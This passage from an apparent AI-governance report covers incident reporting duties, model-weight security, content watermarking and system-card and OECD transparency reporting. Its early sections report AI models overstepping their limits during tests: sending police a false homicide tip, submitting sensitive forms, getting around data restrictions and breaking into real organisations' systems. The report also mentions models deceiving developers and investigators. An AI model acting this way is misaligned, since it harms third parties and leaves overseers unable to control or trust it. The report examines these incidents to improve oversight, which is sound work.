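Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, grouped the behaviour into four types, including submitting sensitive forms and getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable for an unfixed flaw, but it meant the public learned from other sources that the State Department was involved.

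More than four months passed between the first application and the notice to the department. Aydogan gives the date of the notice but not the date Anthropic discovered the applications, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before the discovery.

In a related case with a fuller timeline, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test on 18 July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, but they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict reporting deadline that started at discovery would have shortened the delay by at most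 a week or two.

During this period Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. Anthropic, which described the scan in September, found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. A search for break-ins can easily miss a model filling out a public form, especially if nobody has yet thought of that as a danger.

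The police case also shows how a gap in the instructions can cause trouble. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The US agencies recommend both clear limits in the instructions and technical limits on access. Technical limits are more reliable here, because no engineer can list every unwanted action a model might take on the open web.

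Anthropic cut live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company said the restriction would stay until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". However, tests without the live web may be less realistic.

### Which reporting duties applied

The table compares the main laws and voluntary texts. The deadlines for California and New York are those in each state's law.

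| Text | Legal force | Events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
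| White House statement, October 2026 | Described as mandatory, with no stated penalties | Security incidents involving companies' models | Immediately |
| US agencies' practices | Voluntary | Control incidents and near-misses | Set by severity and circumstances, if at all |
| G7 code, action 4 | Voluntary | Incidents, without a definition | None |

California officials said the Hugging Face case did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is unsurprising, because the state's law, SB 53, does not require developers to report every case in which a model breaks into another company's servers. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls,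 but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. GovAI points out that the EU also doesn't require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

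New York's law was not yet in force in July. Matias and Zhang call it an important step, but object that it identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. This test may miss a smaller model that can do a lot of damage when connected to powerful tools. They also argue that the duty to report should extend to others in the supply chain, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer observe how people use the model.

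After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force made reporting mandatory, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The visa case prompted what Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described as the task force's first "action". The main weakness, as Aydogan's account shows, is that the task force called reporting a national security obligation but did not specify how it would enforce it. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

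For a company, the difference between such a mandate and a voluntary code may be smaller than it sounds. A developer that depends on government contracts or approvals has good reason to comply with a White House demand even without a stated penalty. But the developer still needs to know which events to report, and the task force's remit goes beyond the agencies' definition of a control incident to include hacks and jailbreaks, in which people deliberately get a model past its safeguards.

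### Sharing what went wrong with competitors

The Frontier Model Forum set up a private channel for developers to warn each other. In March 2025 it announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Confidential exchanges can be faster and more detailed than public reports, but outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

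OpenAI's public disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to review its own security evaluations. Anthropic examined more than 141,000 runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and found three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the evaluation environment connected to the internet. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

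This is the strongest example here of incident sharing changing engineering work. Anthropic learned what to look for, found failures it had missed, and changed its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company temporarily stopped outside security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. The Forum's private channel may also have helped, but Anthropic's account starts with the public announcement.

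The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic described later that month. The AI Incident Database, an independent public catalogue, lists the episode as incident 1633 and links it to agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such catalogues let researchers compare cases across companies, but only cases that somebody has made public.

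Public reports still leave a lot out. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August asking for logs and for the number of times in the past year that an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had provided neither. The number would be easier to publish than the logs, which could contain sensitive details about other organisations' systems. It would arguably also be more useful, because a few detailed stories can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

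### GovAI's proposals

GovAI wants lawmakers to close many of these gaps. It recommends that they:

1. Require companies to report near-misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
4. Make it easier to identify which AI agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports.
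7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two proposals would have made the most difference at OpenAI if they had led staff to escalate what they saw in May. The message board was at least a near-miss, and a duty to report it might have forced someone to decide how serious it was before July. Better identification of agents would have helped Hugging Face, which announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection four days after that announcement.

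Near-miss reporting could also bury the important cases if companies reported every blocked attempt, because agents constantly try things that fail. Lawmakers would need to set a severity threshold, which the US agencies have left mostly to developers. A workable rule might cover only cases in which an agent got past at least one control.

Independent investigations face a different problem, because the evidence may include misleading statements from the AI. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to prevent this. Investigators therefore need records of an agent's actions as well as its explanation of them, which strengthens the case for rules on preserving data.

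The safe harbour is the hardest proposal to design. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed and what engineers knew and when, which could help a regulator or someone suing the company. Without protection, lawyers may advise staff to write as little as possible, but too much protection could let a careless developer escape the consequences by reporting the incident promptly. One compromise would stop courts from using the report itself against the company but leave the company liable for the harm. A company that hid a serious incident or destroyed the logs would lose this protection.

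## Protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content

Action 6 of the G7 code covers security, including the security of model weights, and action 7 covers marking AI-generated content. Both call for technical controls that engineers have to build and maintain. Outsiders can download an AI-generated image and look for a mark, but they can't see who is able to copy a company's weights.

### How developers protect weights

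Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and without any filters on the developer's servers. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the thief can also remove safeguards built into the weights and distribute the altered model widely.

Training a large model takes many teams, so a lot of people end up with access to the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several layers of defence:

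- Staff prove their identity with more than a password, for instance with a security key.
- Only approved people can enter the relevant buildings and computing clusters, and only approved software can run there.
- A dedicated team watches who has access and how they use it, looking for unusual behaviour and for access it could remove.
- Engineers harden the systems that hold the weights and use encrypted processing, which protects weights while a model is running as well as in storage.

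Monitoring access is central to the insider-threat programme that the G7 code calls for. An employee with a valid login won't set off an alarm designed for intruders, so the developer has to watch for employees copying far more data than their jobs require.

Developers often describe their security using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale has five levels and draws on 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. According to Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Level 3 should stop cybercrime groups and insiders but not states. The lowest levels are undemanding. When RAND extended the scale to secret training methods, it found that most frontier developers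 might already be taking the measures those levels require.

Some safety frameworks tie these levels to what a model can do. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, examined a version of Google DeepMind's framework. In that version, the company recommended security from about level 2 up to about level 4, with the top level applying once AI could do AI research with almost no human involvement. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible. Stelling and colleagues quote another framework, in which its developer promises controls that will make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The developer doesn't say when "eventually" is or how anyone would measure the difficulty.

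### What developers disclose about their security

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they are "not even fully" at that level (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026).

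That objection is reasonable, but it leaves the public with only a rating that the company disputes. There is less disagreement about the more serious threats. In its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could meet a standard that covered them.

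According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. When researchers scored companies on the White House pledges, the average for weight security was 17%. Companies have also moved security commitments from one document to another, which makes them harder to track.

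Outsiders often learn about security when it fails. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The Next Web reports that in spring 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

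Nobody took any weights in the contractor case, so a company could protect its weights and still lose control over who uses its model. Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means collecting large numbers of the model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new defences have cut the amount of data distillation campaigns collect by about 90 to 99%. Action 6 mentions weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, but not a model's answers.

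Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker plan a theft. Anthropic redacted text from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) on grounds much like those allowed by undertaking VII of the Seoul commitments, and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

The same reasoning doesn't justify withholding everything. A company could publish its target security level, the date of its last outside test and the tester's name without giving an attacker much help. Anthropic already goes some way towards this. The table of contents of its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists a section on weight security that covers notable controls.

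A less public-spirited reason for the gaps is that better protection could slow research. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Companies also cannot do all of this alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that securing hardware supply chains would probably take years and that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence.

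### Signed metadata and hidden watermarks

Companies label AI-generated content mainly by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a pattern in the content itself.

The leading standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When someone generates an image, the software writes a record of where the file came from and whether AI was involved. It links the record to the file mathematically and signs it with a secret key. A checking tool can show who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

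A valid signature doesn't mean that the picture is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, points out that the standard was not designed to establish authenticity. C2PA can reveal tampering with the record and with certain parts of the file, but it doesn't protect the whole file.

The record is also easy to lose. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and people can delete it deliberately. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether AI made an image. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that platforms could deter removal only by treating every unsigned file as suspicious. That would be fair only if cameras and editing programs also signed genuine photographs.

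A hidden watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. For an image, the software slightly changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but a detector can recognise. For text, it favours certain words in a pattern that a statistical test can detect. Ordinary compression usually leaves an image watermark readable, though heavy editing or a deliberate attack may destroy it. The two methods work well together because a platform can sometimes use a surviving watermark to look up a lost record.

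Google uses its SynthID watermark on images, audio and text. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines SynthID with C2PA records and a public checking service. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 it didn't appear to be adding C2PA records to images from its own AI tool, according to an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*).

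Fewer companies mark text. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed Google as watermarking text and found no sign that Anthropic did. OpenAI had developed a method but not deployed it. The company worried that people could defeat the method and that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers, who may rely more on AI to write.

### How many image generators mark their output

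*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) is the most systematic count of watermarking use, covering 50 widely used image generators. The researchers chose the generators from Google and Apple App Store search results and from popular models on Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the files with detection tools and read each provider's documentation and any available code.

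The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Twelve used metadata, including five that followed the C2PA standard, and eight used hidden watermarks, with one system using both. Only nine put a visible mark on the image, and in five of those the user could remove it, sometimes by paying.

Eight of the ten systems from companies that built their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. These numbers are approximate because the researchers accepted providers' statements as evidence of marking and could have missed hidden watermarks that had no public detector.

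By September 2026, the best-known tools commonly marked their output. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable marks in 15 of the files. Six of the ten tools added C2PA records. The sample differs too much from the 2025 study's to compare totals, but some companies had clearly improved. Gemini and xAI's Grok, for example, now added C2PA records, which were missing in the 2025 study.

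### What happens after someone posts the file

Marks help most people only if social media platforms read them and show a label. *Drowning in AI Slop* posted its 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Indicator had run a larger test in March with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

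| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram's rise is striking, but the tests used different tools and the September test was small. In an earlier test, from October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts across five platforms, so the share of posts labelled correctly seems to be rising overall.

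TikTok and YouTube both say they detect AI content using records in the shared C2PA standard, yet neither labelled the OpenAI files, which contained these records. When the researchers downloaded their posts again, the only original marks left were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. This supports the case for hidden watermarks, since a video saved from one platform and posted on another will usually lose its signed C2PA record.

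In a separate sample of 500 public posts, mostly on high-stakes subjects such as war and elections, platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified.

### Why outsiders can check labels more easily

Outsiders can check labelling mainly because it has a product they can see, while weight security has none. Labelling also has a shared technical standard, which weight security lacks, but this explains less of the difference.

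Weight security also has a shared scale, RAND's security levels. Developers cite the levels, and outside experts use them to criticise developers. The scale gives both groups common terms, but as the dispute over level 3 shows, a reviewer can't confidently place a company on it without seeing the company's systems.

To check a hidden watermark, outsiders need both the content and a tool that can read the mark. Anyone can read text from Gemini, but in November 2025 Google let only approved journalists, researchers and media professionals use its online text detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't verify Meta's hidden image watermark in 2025 because Meta hadn't released a detector.

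Public tools for detecting AI-generated content are still patchy. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies that offer AI image, video or audio generation. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the companies with a detector, only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator.

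The standard helps mainly by making checking easier. One free C2PA tool can read records from Adobe, Google, OpenAI and others, so a small university team can test them all in a day. Action 10 of the G7 code encourages organisations to help develop international standards of this kind, including for watermarking and cybersecurity. But C2PA was already in use when the G7 issued the code in October 2023, the same month that Leica released the first consumer camera with the technology.

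Recent progress on detectors is probably due more to law. California has required large AI providers to offer a free detection tool since 2 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). EU rules on marking AI content took effect the same day, with extra time for systems already on the market. Meta and TikTok introduced detectors around this time, according to the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters.

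Weight security could become easier to check without the details becoming public. RAND outlines several ways to do this, including government standards for high-risk developers, a federal programme that authorises AI companies to supply the government, and an industry body that certifies companies. Inspectors would examine the controls, while the public would learn only whether the company had passed. Companies would have to accept an inspector they could not dismiss, which is not a requirement of the G7 code or the Seoul commitments.

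### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. This doesn't breach Action 6, because the G7 text aims to prevent "unsanctioned release", but it leaves little for the action to protect beyond unreleased versions of the model and the data and methods behind it.

Labelling becomes much harder when people run a model at home, because they can leave out the step that adds a mark and the developer won't know. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) identifies open-source tools that people run locally as a point where provenance schemes fail.

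The 2025 count of image generators suggests that marks are often lost when others reuse a model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish many of the most popular image models, include a hidden watermark with some of them. The researchers couldn't detect it in many of the systems built on these companies' models. They also tested five of the most downloaded open models through Hugging Face's standard interface and found no marks from any of them.

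When a developer publishes a model, outsiders can read the code to check whether it adds a watermark, but they have no way to ensure that people use the watermark. Meta has worked with other researchers on building the watermark into the image generation process itself, which could make it harder to leave out.

The G7 code also leaves unclear who would be responsible. Action 7 covers content created with "an organization's advanced AI system", but the G7 did not specify whether that includes a copy running on someone else's computer.

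## Public reporting: system cards and the OECD questionnaire

Outsiders learn about a developer's tests and controls mainly from documents the developer writes. Developers usually carry out action 3 of the G7 code by publishing system cards, each of which describes one model. A report to the OECD describes the whole organisation. The G7 governments asked the OECD to create the questionnaire for these reports so that organisations could show how they apply all 11 of the code's actions.

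### What a system card should contain

The OECD has in effect written a checklist for action 3. In the first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies indicate which of the following they make public:

- The results of evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, including risks to human rights.
- An assessment of the model's effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
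- The results of red-teaming or other tests of whether the model was ready to leave development.
- What the model can do, and any serious limitations that affect which uses suit it.
- Instructions for use and other technical documentation, where relevant.

Undertaking VIII of the Seoul commitments adds an explanation of how outsiders took part in the assessment, if they did.

Neither code sets a level of detail, so a company could touch on every item in a few pages. The codes also set no deadline for publishing the card after a release. Timing is often the hardest part, because test teams have to hand over their results, security staff have to remove details that would help an attacker, and someone has to check that the card describes the version the company is about to release. If the card isn't ready on launch day, the company has to either delay the model or publish the card late.

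### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025 Google released a leading model without a card. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, give the main events:

- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch.
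- 16 April: Google published a short card with a brief section on safety tests. Nolan gives its length as six pages and TIME as eight.
- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations.
- Late June: Google published what appeared to be the longer technical report it had promised.
- 29 August: The campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter of complaint signed by UK lawmakers.

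PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. It said that Google had released the model without a safety report, that the first card had no real detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. TIME counted 60 lawmakers among the signatories, while the letter's page lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

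Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that these groups included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March.

The wording of the commitments supports Google more than the lawmakers allowed. Google said it had tested the model before release, as undertaking I requires. The signatories promised to consider results from outside evaluators and governments only "as appropriate", and undertaking VII, on openness with the public, has no deadline. The lawmakers had a stronger case on undertaking VIII, because the April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so the public learned very little about how outsiders took part.

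The delay still mattered, because the public had been using the model for more than a month by the time of the 28 April update, in which Google concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The institute also received the model too late for its findings to affect the March release.

Calling the release experimental is also a weak reason for delaying the full card. A developer can learn a lot from a trial with a limited group of users, and it may be reasonable to publish the full card afterwards. But a few days before Doshi's explanation, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

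The lawmakers asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. These requests are modest. The letter let Google set the timeline itself, whereas a strict rule that every card must appear on launch day might lead companies to rush their tests or publish thinner cards. Naming the testers would take a sentence or two, if they agreed to be named.

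### Other late or missing cards

Google was not the only signatory to release a model without a full safety report. The table lists the 2025 releases that TIME and Nolan compare. All four developers had signed at Seoul.

| Release | Developer | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (February) | OpenAI | 22 days after release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Google | Short card after 22 days, detailed results after 34 |
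| Llama 4 (April) | Meta | A card about as brief as Google's first one |
| GPT-4.1 (April) | OpenAI | None planned |
| Grok 4 (July) | xAI | None at release |
| GPT-5 (August) | OpenAI | Same day |

These cases show that the same company can publish a card on time for one product and late for another. OpenAI had its report ready when it launched GPT-5, but the one for Deep Research came three weeks after launch, although OpenAI said it had tested that product rigorously beforehand. The cases can't show how often cards are late, since journalists chose most of them because something had gone wrong.

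OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That fairly describes the model's place in OpenAI's range, but by this reasoning a company can release a widely used model without a card as long as it also sells a stronger one. Google relied on the word "experimental" in much the same way, and the G7 governments left "significant" undefined in action 3, so in each case the developer decides whether its own product needs a report.

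Anthropic made the clearest promise on timing in its first submission to the OECD, the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which states that the company publishes a card or an addendum with each model release. Its 2026 cards also contain far more than Google's first one did. They include inconclusive results and tests on which a new model did worse than its predecessor, so readers who disagree with Anthropic's conclusions can see some of the evidence behind them.

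### How the OECD questionnaire works

A system card can show how a model did on a test, but it often leaves out who in the company saw the result and what they could do about it. The OECD questionnaire is supposed to cover these internal processes. G7 ministers agreed in March 2024 to develop a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD tried out a draft that summer and launched the questionnaire in February 2025.

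The first version had 39 questions under seven themes:

| Theme | Questions | An example of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How do you test whether a model is fit to move beyond development? |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How do you limit access to model weights? |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | What does your public documentation include? |
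| Governance and incident management | 8 | Do you keep records of how you dealt with incidents? |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | Do you label or watermark AI-generated content? |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | What research do you fund on security, bias and reliability? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Do you support digital education? |

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can file a report if it is based in an eligible country. The OECD's definition of advanced AI covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, so many ordinary products would qualify. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed a report in both years.

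The organisation submits its own answers online, and the OECD publishes them in full. The OECD states that it does not review, screen, verify or redact reports before publication. It also states that recognition for taking part is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the G7 code. In the first version of the questionnaire, the organisation ticked a box to confirm that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge.

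The governments therefore monitor the code by asking companies about their own practices and publishing the replies. If an answer is wrong, a journalist, a customer or an employee has to notice. This is a weak check, but it's better than having nothing in writing, because a company that has publicly described its insider-threat programme will find it harder to deny later that it claimed to have one.

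### Which companies have filed

Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. They filed 31 between June and September 2026 and four more by late November. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 appear to have filed again in 2026.

Participation seems to depend a lot on which governments promote the questionnaire. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and nine of the first 25 reports came from Japanese organisations, while none came from French ones. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and nine of that summer's 31 reports were French, including one from RATP, the Paris public transport operator.

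When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of its questionnaire in May, it listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it. Only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. The OECD originally encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but has since set a cut-off of 15 January 2027.

The table covers the 20 Seoul signatories. The 2025 page counts come from an annex to a study of the first reports, which was written by two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT).

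| Signatory | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Yes |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Yes |
| Google | 28 pages | Apparently yes |
| Amazon | 23 pages | Pledged, but not filed |
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Yes |
| Cohere | None | Yes |
| Mistral AI | None | Pledged, but not filed |
| The other 13 | None | None |

Six of the 20 signatories have filed at least once. All six had already published a safety framework, so none of the signatories that outsiders know least about has filed. The three Chinese companies seem to be ineligible, because the OECD limits participation to organizations from its member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI, and places that have adopted its recommendation on AI. Meta, IBM, Nvidia, xAI, Samsung and Naver have not filed either, although all are based in OECD countries.

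Seventeen organisations joined the task force that advised on the design of the questionnaire, but fewer than half of them submitted a report in the first round.

### What the first reports contained

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's analysis of the first round by Perset and Fialho Esposito, covered the first 20 reports. Announcing it, the OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. This conclusion is based on the companies' own accounts of their practices.

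The analysis is more useful for showing which practices companies claim and which they don't. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, says that organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger further safeguards. Companies with consumer products published system cards, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public can't read. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few used watermarks or signed records. Organisations commonly engaged with academics and governments, but their engagement with civil society was less developed.

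The summary ends by saying that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception", but twenty volunteers can't establish a norm, especially when most of the Seoul signatories did not take part.

The Brookings and CDT study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), is more critical. It draws on 24 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports, 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviews with questionnaire designers, civil society groups, developers and deployers.

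They found that the organisations had answered different questions under the same headings. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight answered as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A reader comparing how two companies test their models may therefore find that one company's answer describes a specific model while the other's describes a company committee.

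Many of the answers were too general to check. The OECD phrased many questions as "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy. For instance, companies wrote that they had privacy policies and practices but gave little detail on how they hid personal information in training data. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well the programmes worked.

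A more serious problem was that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. A reader could easily mistake a pilot project for a company-wide procedure. The OECD could fix this with little effort by asking companies to mark each practice as planned, on trial or in use, and to give the date it started.

About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages. In Anthropic's report, by a simple count, 33 of the 39 answers do little more than direct the reader to another part of the company's website. The OECD asked whether Anthropic had a programme to detect insider threats, how often it reviewed its security measures and how it protected model weights. Anthropic answered all of these by naming two sections of its Transparency Hub.

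Links save the company from writing the same thing twice, and the linked pages may well give more detail than a short answer could. But the company can change those pages at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what Anthropic claimed in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues suggest copying the relevant text into the report. They also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny, which could answer in the greatest detail, sometimes gave the least specific answers and relied on documents they had already published.

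A report's length does not reliably indicate its quality. Microsoft's report runs to 60 pages and Anthropic's to ten, partly because they made different choices about what to repeat. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, wrote 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), Hersey also noted the wide variation among reports and signs that EU law had influenced the answers.

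### Whether reporting changed anything inside companies

The best evidence that the exercise affected companies comes from several participants, who told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible because a policy officer can't answer 39 questions on security, testing, training data and incidents without asking the people who do the work, and may find that two teams each thought the other was keeping the incident log.

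Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the organisations that filed, most of them Japanese and four from the United States. Bogen and colleagues, summarising the interviews, write that the organisations took part for various reasons and that some were concerned about the balance between flexible and standard questions. According to the OECD's summary, some organisations wanted to signal support for international norms, while others were preparing for regulation or reassuring clients.

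Better coordination is a real benefit, but a much smaller change than revising a test or delaying a release. The organisations that gave this evidence also chose to take part and had little reason to call the exercise a waste of time. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies to explain how their governance has changed over time, whether because of the questionnaire or for other reasons. Without that information, it's difficult to tell which practices the G7 code brought about and which ones companies already had and simply described.

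For the largest developers, the second explanation is usually more likely. Anthropic could answer most questions by pointing to existing pages. Smaller companies may have gained more, since filling in the questionnaire could show them which procedures they lacked. Many of them gave detailed answers about risk assessment and testing but wrote little about governance, possibly because they had few formal arrangements to describe. Some also used the report partly to advertise their compliance expertise.

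The study's survey suggests that the reports had a limited audience. About half of the respondents, who were people in the AI community, knew of the questionnaire but not in detail. Awareness is probably lower among business customers, who could put commercial pressure on developers.

Participants in both the OECD and Tokyo consultations objected to ranking the reports. Those in the OECD consultation said ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. They have a point, because a company that admits a gap might score lower than one that hides it behind a general statement. But if nobody compares the reports, a company with strong practices gains little from describing them carefully. Rewarding specific and verifiable answers, including admissions of weakness, would address much of the objection.

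### What version 2.0 changed

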